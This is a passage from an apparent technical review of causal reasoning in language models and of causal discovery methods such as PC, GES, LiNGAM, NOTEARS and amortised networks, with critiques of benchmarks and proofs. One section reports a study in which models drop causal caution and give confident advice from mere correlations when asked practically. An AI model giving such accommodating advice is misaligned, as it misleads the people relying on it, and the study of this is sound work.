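Roy and Parbhoo illustrate the problem with the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. These graphs are Markov equivalent, as the introduction explained, although Roy and Parbhoo write that they are not and that the information needed to tell them apart is present. Corr2Cause does not require telling them apart. "V₁ causes V₃" is true in the chain and false in the fork, so it does not follow from the list and the right answer is "no".

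The proposed solution is an agent that breaks the problem into smaller questions. A language model first suggests up to eight candidate graphs. A separate program then picks a question to which the candidates imply different answers, such as whether V₃ would change after an intervention on V₁. The language model answers, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that imply that answer. The assumed error rate is one in ten, so each answer multiplies the odds of a graph that implies it against one that doesn't by nine.

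This procedure involves no interventions. The language model answers from the same list of correlations, which either a chain or a fork could have produced. The convergence proof assumes that the model answers correctly more than half of the time, which would require information that the correlations don't contain. The yes-or-no answers also come at the end of the same long text, so by Roy and Parbhoo's argument about similar texts, the model should struggle to choose between them.

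The proof's guarantee is also too strong. With eight candidate graphs and a model that errs 1% of the time, it gives a probability of at least 92% of choosing the right graph after a single question. But one yes-or-no answer can lead to at most two different graphs, so if all eight are equally likely, the chance of choosing the right one is at most 25%.

The agent nevertheless raised Qwen3-30B's F1 score on Corr2Cause from 32.8 to 92.1 without changing the model's weights. Corr2Cause questions contain everything needed to answer them, so the agent probably helped the model keep track of that information, which the model that mixed up A and E failed to do. The result also weakens the impossibility claim, because the same model could evidently extract most of the relevant information.

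Roy and Parbhoo built an extended benchmark with larger graphs of up to 24 variables. The agent averaged about 83% to 86%, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned model. But the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions is "no", so a program that always answers "no" would score 100%. The fine-tuned model may have done badly because its training data included many questions with the answer "yes" (up to 46% for the larger graphs, according to the paper).

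### What training changes

Several research groups have tried to teach causal reasoning directly. In 2024, Vashishtha and colleagues proposed axiomatic training, in which a model sees many examples of a general rule, such as that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A transformer with 67 million parameters, trained mainly on short causal chains, could apply this rule to longer chains and to graphs with branches. It did about as well as much larger models such as GPT-4. Because the questions stated the causal links, the model learned to reason about a given causal graph without learning to discover one.

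Developers now also train most language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Chang and Geng argue that this cannot teach causal reasoning. They call it "rung collapse" when a model answers a question from a higher rung of Pearl's ladder with reasoning from a lower one, for example by treating a correlation as the effect of an intervention. Xun's small networks often made this mistake. If the answer happens to be right, the reward reinforces the bad reasoning.

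Rewarding correct answers can reinforce bad reasoning, but only on questions where good and bad reasoning give the same answer. When correlation and causal effect differ, a model that confuses them gives the wrong answer and loses the reward. The risk therefore does not justify Chang and Geng's conclusion that rewarding outcomes provides no information about interventions.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) provides evidence that such rewards can work. Its questions were generated from random causal graphs with ten variables and covered seven kinds of interventional and counterfactual effect. Some used familiar variable names in plausible relations, some familiar names in random relations, and others meaningless strings of letters. The answers had to include a number with four decimal places, which is much harder to guess than yes or no.

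The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a small set of worked solutions, then compared several ways of continuing its training. In the most successful one, the model wrote several solutions to each of 3,500 questions, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that question. The score depended only on the final answer and its format.

| Test | After worked solutions | More worked solutions | Reward for final answers |
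|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 51.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% |
| Questions that require adjusting for a confounder | 39.2% | 53.9% | 86.5% |
| Questions with missing information | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.5% |

The middle row is the most relevant to rung collapse, because a model that used raw correlations would fail those questions. For the bottom row, the prompt told the model how to respond if information was missing. When the researchers removed the line naming the kind of effect, the average for the two methods that rewarded the model's own answers fell by only about 3 points, compared with 31 for the model trained on more worked solutions.

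On the standard questions, OpenAI's o3 scored only 55.4%, but comparing it with the trained model is not entirely fair. In Chen and colleagues' own sample question, the probability of an outcome is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether the outcome would have been more likely if congestion had been high instead of low. The right answer is no, but the answer key lists yes. If other questions of this type share the error, the trained model learned to reproduce it, while o3 lost points for correct reasoning. On this type, o3 scored 30% and the trained model 90%. Excluding this type, their averages are about 60% and 94%, so most of the gap remains.

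All the tests use artificial questions similar to those in training. Clarke and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models made similar gains, object that Chen and colleagues did not investigate whether their models' gains came from shortcuts. However, the confounding test and the removal of the line naming the effect address some shortcuts. A stronger test would use questions from an unrelated source.

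Chang and Geng propose criticising the reasoning instead of the answer, for instance by pointing out an unexamined confounder. They first measured how often six models fell for causal traps in 1,360 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5.2 at 3.7%. These rates are almost identical to the models' error rates, so they reveal little about how often models reach right answers for wrong reasons. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In a larger run with new prompts, the rate for Llama 3.3 fell from 15.1% to 3.8%.

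GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% of its mistakes when it was told only that its answer was wrong, and 77.6% when it was given a causal critique. The comparison includes only about 50 mistakes, and in this experiment the researchers used the benchmark's answers to decide which cases needed a critique. The result still suggests that the model often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it.

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which requires no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. For example, three bags of four apples contain 12 apples. With five apples per bag there would be 15, and with four again there should be 12. The model passes the check if its first and third answers match, even if both are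 wrong.

The researchers tried this on small open models, discarding responses until the two answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. The method made little difference on the original school mathematics problems but helped most models with altered versions. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models but hurt the others.

Matching answers are weak evidence of causal reasoning, because the model can copy its first answer when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues found that this copying can happen when they use the check as a training reward, and they recommend stopping training early. The model can also produce the three answers separately, which takes more compute but makes copying harder.

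### Applying causal knowledge in practice

A manager who asks for advice usually doesn't say that the question is about causes, whereas benchmark questions make this explicit. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models still point out that a correlation does not establish an effect. The six scenarios concerned companies' use of generative AI. Each reported a correlation that could have another explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Half of the prompts asked for an academic assessment and half for practical advice.

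GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of the academic cases, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a justification, only one of 200 responses remained cautious. After Okumura asked the models to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 71.4% and 100% of the responses showed the missing caution.

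Because the follow-up request mentions the problem, the models' answers do not show that they would have noticed it on their own, but they do show that the earlier advice did not result from ignorance. The health minister from the introduction could get a correct explanation of confounding from any of these models and, by wording the question differently, a recommendation based on the 74% and the 32%.

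The models' performance also varies with the kind of causal task. *CCRV-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, compares a baseline with a version that adds constraints. GPT-5.5 scored 82.3% on identifying causal relations in both versions, but its accuracy in predicting the outcome of an intervention fell from 94.2% in the baseline to 76.6% with the added constraints.

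## Algorithms that search for a causal graph

Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data are older than language models. They don't use the names of the variables, so they can't produce a graph by recalling what is already known about those variables. Each algorithm gives the right answer if its stated assumptions hold.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every two variables and removes the link if the two are independent given some set of the other variables. If there are no hidden confounders and the data are faithful to the graph, two variables have a direct causal link exactly when no such set exists.

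Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate the PC algorithm on a graph with four variables. The graph has the same shape as one for a slightly unreliable version of the gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects how well done the meat is. The algorithm's only input is records of the four variables.

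1. It links every pair, which gives six links.
2. It tests each pair for independence. The gas and the igniter are independent, so it removes their link.
3. It repeats the tests among cases with the same value of a third variable. Among cases with the same flame, neither the gas nor the igniter carries any information about the meat, so two more links disappear. The flame's links to the gas, the igniter and the meat survive all further tests.
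4. It looks for colliders. The gas and the igniter both have a link to the flame but not to each other. If the flame were the middle of a chain or fork, they would be correlated. They are not, so the flame must be a collider: gas → flame ← igniter.
5. It orients the remaining link. An arrow from the meat to the flame would make the flame a collider between the gas and the meat as well. But those two are correlated and become independent once the flame is fixed, which is the opposite of how a collider behaves. The arrow therefore runs from the flame to the meat.

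PC has now recovered the whole graph. Without records of the igniter, it would have found no collider and returned gas – flame – meat without arrowheads, because the chain, the reversed chain and the fork are Markov equivalent.

With unlimited records, PC finds the correct equivalence class if its assumptions hold and its independence tests are accurate. Glymour and colleagues note that this guarantee gives no error probabilities for a limited number of records. One mistake can also cause others. If the igniter's influence is too weak for the tests to detect, PC misses the igniter's link and therefore the collider that oriented the other two links. A related algorithm, FCI, remains correct with unlimited records even when there are hidden confounders, but its output leaves more possibilities open.

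### When effects cancel

Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose a building's heating responds to an outdoor sensor. When the outdoor temperature rises by one unit, the heating falls by 0.8 units, and each unit of heating raises the indoor temperature by 0.5. Each unit of outdoor temperature also directly raises the indoor temperature by 0.4. The indirect effect through the heating is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, which cancels the direct effect.

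Indoor and outdoor temperatures are then uncorrelated, and PC removes the link between them. Since both still correlate with the heating, PC marks the heating as a collider and outputs a graph in which the indoor temperature causes the heating. More data would not correct this mistake.

Exact cancellation has probability zero if the effect strengths are random, although engineers may design a heating system to come close to it. Near-cancellation is a more common problem. If the direct effect were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the correlation would be 0.05, and a standard test would need about 1,500 records to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

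### Searching by score

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) gives each graph a score and looks for the best one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which can be written as

log-likelihood − (k/2) × log n,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of records. The log-likelihood measures how probable the graph makes the data after fitting its parameters. The second term penalises complexity, much as the compression account of shortcuts charges for the length of a rule.

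The number of possible causal graphs grows too quickly to try them all, from 25 on three variables to 29,281 on five. GES therefore starts with no links, repeatedly adds the link that raises the score most, and then removes links as long as doing so raises the score.

For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, adding a link between them raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) × log(1 − r²), where n is the number of records. In model A from the introduction, r is 0.8, so 100 records give a gain of 51.1 against a penalty of 2.3, and GES adds the link. With a correlation of 0.05 and 1,000 records, the gain is 1.3 and the penalty is 3.5, so GES leaves the link out. It would need about 3,200 records to add it. X → Y and Y → X always receive the same score here, which is why GES searches over equivalence classes instead of individual graphs. Like PC, GES has a guarantee only for unlimited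 data.

### Direction from non-normal noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can distinguish graphs within an equivalence class. It assumes linear effects, no hidden confounders and noise that does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

Suppose one coin flip sets X to 1 or −1, a second sets the noise to 1 or −1, and Y = X + noise. The best linear prediction of Y from X is X itself, and the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. The four equally likely cases are:

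| X | Noise | Y | Error when predicting Y from X | Error when predicting X from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the causal direction, the error is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever X is. In the reverse direction, it is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. The reverse error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so LiNGAM rejects Y → X. With normal noise, the errors would be independent of the input in both directions, and the method could not tell which direction is causal. Related methods apply the same test to nonlinear equations.

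### Orienting arrows by experiment

Experiments can orient links without assumptions about noise. Randomising a variable removes the influence of its causes but preserves its influence on its effects. Suppose PC returns gas – flame – meat, and an experimenter then sets the flame at random. If the flame no longer correlates with the gas but still correlates with the meat, the graph must be gas → flame → meat.

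Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to identify a whole causal graph. They assume no hidden confounders, no feedback and perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and some graphs require that many. If an experiment can randomise many variables independently, about log₂(N) + 1 are enough.

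With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the other digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and not the other. Variable 111 is randomised every time, so these experiments can't reveal its causes, and the experimenter adds a fourth round of observation without randomising anything. Randomising one variable at a time would take seven experiments.

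Data sets often contain some interventions, but not enough to orient every edge. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) shows that interventions split equivalence classes into smaller ones, and extends GES to search these.

### NOTEARS: graph search by gradient

PC and GES add or remove one link at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced these discrete steps with a smooth optimisation problem that gradient-based methods can solve. Their method, NOTEARS, represents the graph as a table of numbers, the matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the effect of variable i on variable j. An entry of zero means no arrow. If X is the table of n records, the loss is

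(1/2n) × ‖X − XW‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of W).

The first part is the squared error from predicting each variable from the others, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. Minimising this loss alone would produce cycles, because if X helps to predict Y, then Y also helps to predict X. NOTEARS therefore requires that

tr(exp(W∘W)) = d,

where d is the number of variables. W∘W is W with every entry squared, which makes all entries positive or zero. The matrix exponential, exp, adds up the identity matrix and all powers of W∘W, dividing the k-th power by k!. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the k-th power, a diagonal entry is positive only if some path of k arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Without cycles, only the identity matrix contributes to the trace, which is then exactly d. Squaring the entries prevents positive and negative cycles from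 cancelling.

With two variables and weights a and b in opposite directions, the trace exceeds d by e^(ab) + e^(−ab) − 2. This excess is 0.42 when a = b = 0.8, 0.006 when b falls to 0.1, and 0 when b reaches 0. It changes smoothly with the weights, so an optimizer can use its gradient to weaken a cycle. NOTEARS adds a penalty for the excess to the loss and raises the penalty in rounds, usually fewer than ten, until almost no excess remains. It then sets small weights to zero.

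In simulations with up to 100 variables, NOTEARS clearly outperformed a fast version of GES when the graphs had many arrows. Zheng and colleagues also tested both methods on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in 7,466 human immune cells, for which biologists have a widely accepted graph with 20 arrows. They scored each method by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to obtain the accepted graph. Both methods scored 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

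### A shortcut in the benchmarks

NOTEARS succeeded in simulations partly because effects in the simulated data tended to have a higher variance than their causes. Its loss sums the variance that the graph leaves unexplained. A variable without causes contributes all of its variance, so the loss is usually lower when the graph treats high-variance variables as effects. Suppose X has a variance of 1 and Y equals 2X plus noise of variance 1, as in an example from the introduction. The table shows the unexplained variance for each direction, before and after a change in the unit of X.

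| Unit of X | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 |
| Millimetres | 100 + 1 = 101 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

The loss favours the correct arrow in centimetres and the wrong one in millimetres, although a change of unit cannot change what causes what.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that standard simulations hide this problem. In these simulations, each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. They defined "varsortability" as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations but only 0.57 in the immune-cell data.

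Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately crude method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. On the simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse and recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Rescaling does not affect PC or the version of GES they tested.

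Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, independently found the same weakness. On 1,000 records of four variables, NOTEARS came close to the true graph, but then reversed an arrow when all variables had the same variance. LiNGAM found the right graph both times. When Kaiser and Sipos repeatedly doubled the scale of one variable, NOTEARS went from labeling it a cause to labeling it an effect. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, showed that someone who can change only some of the variances can still control the resulting graph.

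Variance is a shortcut here, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but NOTEARS's bias toward high-variance effects comes from its loss function rather than from training on the benchmark. Researchers mistook the match between that loss and their simulator for skill at causal discovery.

Rescaling doesn't remove every such pattern. In a chain of three variables with effects of 1 and noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 to 0.82 along the chain, and rescaling doesn't change it. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, describe a related pattern, in which the share of a variable's variance that the others explain reveals its place in the causal order. They propose a simulator that draws a graph and then samples uniformly from all the correlation matrices compatible with it.

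### A partial defence

*Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (Ng, Huang and Zhang, 2023) disputes that varsortability explains the results. It constructs a three-variable system in which variance always increases along the causal order, yet a graph with one reversed arrow leaves less variance unexplained (1.92) than the true graph (2.00). NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations.

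Their alternative explanation is that the theory behind the loss guarantees the right graph only if all variables have roughly equal noise variances, and rescaling breaks this condition. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and many arrows, the noise variances were equal before rescaling, but afterwards the largest was on average about 2,079 times the smallest. On this view, NOTEARS should be expected to fail after rescaling.

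The two explanations overlap, because with two variables and equal noise variances, the effect always has the higher variance. The defence shows that NOTEARS is right when the noise variances are equal, but this does not make the method safer to use, since researchers rarely know whether the variances are equal in the units they used.

Ng and colleagues also found a problem with the gradient-based search. One version of GOLEM allows unequal noise variances, and its best-scoring solution should be correct whatever units the variables are measured in. With 50 variables and a million records, its graphs needed an average of 120 corrections to match the true equivalence class, compared with 1.6 for PC and 0.6 for fast GES. An empty graph would have needed 50. The same version did well when it started from fast GES's solution, so the optimiser had probably been getting stuck in poor solutions.

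The final step of NOTEARS can also favour it in comparisons. Researchers usually delete weights smaller than 0.3 in magnitude, and the standard simulations contain no true weights smaller than 0.5. Ng and colleagues point out that this cutoff relies on knowing the range of the true weights.

### Limits of neural causal discovery

Several newer methods use neural networks in place of linear equations. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods can work when all the theoretical assumptions hold but the data are limited. They used a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence the graph implies to be stronger than λ. Only about half of random nonlinear systems with six variables and few arrows met this condition for λ = 0.03, and about a fifth met it for λ = 0.1. For linear systems, earlier work had proved that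 the share of systems that meet the condition shrinks exponentially as graphs grow.

To separate the effect of limited data from the difficulty of the search, they scored every possible graph on five variables for each of 90 simulated systems. They first trained a separate network for each variable with each possible set of direct causes.

| Records | Systems with the right equivalence class |
|---|---|
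| 80 | 6 of 90 |
| 250 | 26 of 90 |
| 2,500 | 34 of 90 |
| 8,000 | 35 of 90 |

The systems that needed 8,000 records all had an estimated λ below 0.05, while those that needed only 20 had values around 0.2.

Olko and colleagues also compared four practical methods on the same data with the same tuning. The F1 scores below are for the equivalence class, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
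|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Olko and colleagues write that every method got more than half of the links wrong, but this is hard to reconcile with scores such as 0.85. More data hardly helped. On graphs with ten variables, DCDI stopped improving after about 250 records and DiBS after about 800.

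They conclude that the field needs a different approach. There is good evidence that near-violations of faithfulness are part of the cause, but they are not the whole explanation. Across 90 systems with ten variables, the rank correlation between the estimated λ and the methods' average error was −0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. In a smaller version of the exhaustive test, the average number of wrong graphs that scored significantly better than the right one fell from 45.5 with 800 records to 1.3 with 8,000. More data therefore kept improving the scores after the practical methods had levelled off. Those methods use one network for many possible sets of causes and cannot check every graph, which may account for part of the gap. The study also used only observational data, and interventions can reveal dependences that nearly cancel when a system is left alone.

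### Which assumptions fail on real data

Simulations satisfy most of the algorithms' assumptions by design, and tests on real data have been narrow. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers from major machine learning conferences. Of the papers that used real data, 35% used only the immune-cell data set. Fewer than 10% of papers checked whether the discovered graphs predicted the results of interventions.

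*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one real data set departs from what causal discovery methods need. The data set covers 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters, with 71 kinds of corporate action, such as exit plans, and 11 items from financial statements. Three annotators used accounting knowledge to judge whether each action directly affects each item, without seeing the data. Their judgments gave 222 action-item pairs with a direct effect and 429 without one.

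The data were difficult in several ways:

- **Extreme values.** Even after the researchers capped outliers, the top 1% of rows carried between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares.
- **Persistence.** Five of the 11 items were hard to distinguish from random walks, so neighbouring quarters supplied little independent evidence.
- **Rare actions.** Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% probability took about 752 occurrences, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer.
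- **Bundling.** The median action coincided with another action by the same company in 89% of cases, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The researchers then scored how well each method ranked direct pairs above the others, with 0.5 as the nominal chance level. They compared pairs that share an action and, separately, pairs that share a financial item.

| Method | Same action | Same item |
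|---|---|---|
| PCMCI+ (related to PC) | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| DYNOTEARS (NOTEARS for time series) | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| Granger test | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| Simple correlation over time | 0.824 | 0.643 |

No discovery method beat simple correlation, even though the researchers chose each method's settings using the correct answers. The scores in the first column are inflated for every method because some items have many direct causes and others almost none. A rule that ignored the company data and used only how often annotators had linked an item to other actions scored 0.860. The second column removes this advantage, and its uncertainty ranges for the Granger test and simple correlation overlap. PCMCI+ was too slow to run without restrictions, so its result does not show that the full algorithm would fail.

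In a further test, Jonnalagedda and colleagues took the causes from the annotators' graph instead of using an algorithm to find them. Once an item's direct causes are held fixed, actions with no direct effect on it should become independent of it. But 64% to 83% of the associations already detected for such actions persisted, depending on how the researchers scaled the data. For items such as income and cash flow, the ranking score fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on unscaled data. Hidden common causes could explain this, but so could gaps in the graph or limits of the statistical tests. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, and no experiment confirmed any of them.

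### Comparison with predictive networks

Discovery algorithms and networks trained to predict can receive the same records, but they differ in what they assume and what they return.

| | Assumptions about causes | Guarantee with unlimited data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive network | None | At best, accurate predictions while conditions stay the same | A prediction |
| PC and GES | No hidden confounders, faithfulness | Correct equivalence class | A graph, often with some undirected links |
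| LiNGAM | No hidden confounders, linear effects, non-normal noise | Correct graph | A graph with all arrows oriented |
| NOTEARS | No hidden confounders, linear effects, nearly equal noise variances | Correct graph, if the optimiser finds the best solution | A graph with all arrows oriented and weighted |

On records from model A, the output of the introduction's one-weight network gives no sign that its prediction will fail if someone sets Y. PC returns a link without an arrowhead, which means that the direction can't be determined from the records. LiNGAM and NOTEARS return an arrow anyway, but its direction depends on chance variation in the sample, because the noise in model A is normal and both variables have the same variance.

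LiNGAM assumes non-normal errors, so a user can check whether the errors look normal and, if they do, disregard the arrow. But as Jonnalagedda and colleagues note, users cannot in general verify faithfulness or the absence of hidden confounders from observational data, so even PC's more cautious output depends on knowledge from outside the data.

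## Networks trained to output causal graphs

PC, GES and NOTEARS use hand-designed procedures to find causal graphs. A network can also learn such a procedure by gradient descent, if it trains on many data sets whose graphs are known. The trained network takes a new data set and returns a graph, usually within seconds. Researchers call this amortised causal discovery, because one long training run replaces a separate search for each data set. These networks store a method of inference in their weights, rather than one particular graph as the transformer of Nichani and colleagues did.

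### How the training works

Real data sets with known graphs are rare, so the training data come from a simulator. Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, introduced a typical example called AVICI. Its training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator draws a random causal graph with 2 to 50 variables and a random equation for each variable.
2. It uses the equations to produce a table of 200 records. In half of the tables, 50 records come from interventions, with a mark on each variable that the simulator set.
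3. The whole table enters a transformer. Its layers alternate between attention across the variables within a record and attention across the records of a variable.
4. The network summarises each variable in two vectors, u for its role as a cause and v for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is σ(τ × uᵢ·vⱼ + b), where σ turns any number into a probability and training adjusts τ and b.
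5. Gradient descent changes the weights to bring these probabilities closer to the true graph.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, write the loss in its simplest form, as the average over all ordered pairs of variables of

−A × log P − (1 − A) × log(1 − P),

where P is the predicted probability of the arrow, and A is 1 if the arrow exists and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true graph is X → Y, and the network gives this arrow a probability of 0.9 and the reverse arrow 0.2. The loss is then (0.105 + 0.223)/2 = 0.164. If the network gave both arrows 0.5, the loss would be 0.693.

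Shuffling the records does not change AVICI's output, and reordering the variables only reorders the output to match. The network therefore can't learn that causes tend to be in the first column. It can also process tables larger than those in its training data.

The loss scores each arrow separately, so it does not rule out cycles. AVICI adds a penalty for them, as NOTEARS does. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prevents them by putting the variables in a causal order and pointing every link from an earlier variable to a later one. Its network gives each pair of variables a probability of being linked and each variable a score that sets its place in the order.

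### What such a network can know

The loss is lowest when the probability the network gives an arrow equals that arrow's frequency among the simulated worlds that could have produced the data table. The simulator therefore supplies the assumptions that a designer would otherwise build into an algorithm.

In the example from the introduction, X has variance 1 and Y equals 2X plus noise of variance 1, but a reversed model with unequal noise variances produces the same data. If a simulator generates both models equally often, the best possible network gives each direction a probability of 0.5, however many records it receives. If the simulator instead gives every variable noise of variance 1, it never generates the reversed model, and a network trained on its tables would learn to give X → Y a probability near 1. That network would have learned the equal-noise assumption behind NOTEARS from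 its training data.

Turning the probabilities into a graph can hide this uncertainty. Suppose a table is equally likely to have come from the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain or the fork X ← Y → Z. The arrows Y → Z and Y → X each appear in two of the three graphs, so the best network gives each a probability of 2/3 and its reverse 1/3. If a user keeps every arrow above 0.5, as Lorch and colleagues do when they score AVICI's graphs, the result is always the fork, which is right only a third of the time. PC would leave both links without arrowheads.

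Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested whether a trained network behaves as this theory predicts. They used CSIvA, another transformer that learns to predict graphs from simulated tables. In one test, Y equals −X plus noise, and both X and the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. LiNGAM can identify the direction because no linear model fits in reverse. But a nonlinear model in that direction, X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) plus noise, produces exactly the same data.

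A network trained only on the linear model or only on the curved one found the right direction in new tables from the model it was trained on. A network trained on equal numbers of both did no better than a coin flip. None of the networks that Montagna and colleagues tested on linear models with normal noise beat a coin flip either. According to Montagna and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Lopez-Paz and colleagues expressed the hope that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need for assumptions about how the data were generated. In these tests, the networks still relied on such assumptions, which were built into their training data.

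*CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideally trained network recovers the true graph from unlimited records, provided that its possible worlds with different graphs never produce the same data. The paper's simulator does not meet this condition because it includes linear equations with normal noise, as in models A and B from the introduction. It also includes probability tables for categorical variables, which can produce any relation between two such variables in either direction.

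Qiao and colleagues also trained copies of CDFM further on pairs of variables with Y = X + bX³ plus noise. With normal noise and b = 0, a copy was right about half the time, as the theory requires. When the absolute value of b was at least 0.1, it was right in 97% to 100% of cases. These results show that the architecture can learn the limits of identifiability with extra training, but not that the general-purpose model has learned them without it.

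### Worlds unlike those in training

A network might still learn a general method that works for mechanisms its simulator never produced. Montagna and colleagues tested this with linear mechanisms, nonlinear mechanisms with added noise, and "post-nonlinear" mechanisms, which cube the result after adding the noise. They trained each network on 15,000 tables of 1,500 records each and gave every variable the same variance, which removes the variance shortcut described earlier.

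The networks made few mistakes on new tables whose mechanisms they had seen in training. Their error rate was close to 50% on mechanisms they had not seen, and results for unfamiliar noise distributions were unpredictable. Training on two or three kinds of mechanism, with the same total number of tables, cut the error on linear and nonlinear data from about 50% to about 20%. Training on a mix of noise distributions usually kept the error below 10%. A designer can therefore widen the range of data a network handles, but has to anticipate the relevant mechanisms.

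Lorch and colleagues were more optimistic about AVICI. They trained it on tables with normally distributed noise, then tested it on other types of graph, effect strengths not seen in training, and noise with more extreme values. Using only observational data, AVICI had an F1 score for arrows of 0.67 on linear systems, compared with 0.55 for GES. On nonlinear systems it scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the next-best method.

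The shift still made AVICI less accurate. In a test on nonlinear systems with some interventional records, its score for ranking possible arrows (1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 on familiar data to 0.65 on unfamiliar data. On simulated gene activity without interventions, AVICI's F1 was zero because it gave no correct arrow a probability above 0.5. With interventional records, its F1 rose to 0.34, while no rival method exceeded 0.1.

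Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. In their main comparison, Lorch and colleagues kept linear systems linear between training and testing, whereas Montagna and colleagues changed the type of equation. Montagna and colleagues also used only two variables, so their graphs had no colliders. In larger graphs, a network that has learned to recognise colliders can use them as a clue to causal direction, and this clue can remain valid when the type of equation changes.

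### The models of 2026

Several research groups have since tried to cover as many kinds of world as possible. They call their networks foundation models because one trained network should work on many data sets without further training.

- **Arrow** trained on more than 100 million simulated data sets with up to 100 variables.
- **CDFM** also learned to mark pairs of variables with a hidden confounder, which 15% of its training batches contained.
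- **TabCausal** trained on both observational and interventional records from a wide range of graphs, equations and noise distributions.
- **FoundCause**, which Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) describe in *FoundCause*, receives ready-made statistics about every pair of variables, such as their correlation. It reports hidden confounders separately from arrows.
- **CauScale** specialises in large graphs.
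- **DAG-FM** repeatedly identifies a variable without effects and predicts its causes, using components that specialise in different mechanisms.

Each group's comparisons tend to favour its own model. Qiao and colleagues tested CDFM on 15 families of simulated mechanisms, most of which resemble those in its training simulator. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true arrow above a randomly chosen absent one. With 100 variables, CDFM scored above 0.87, compared with about 0.75 for the best rival of the same type.

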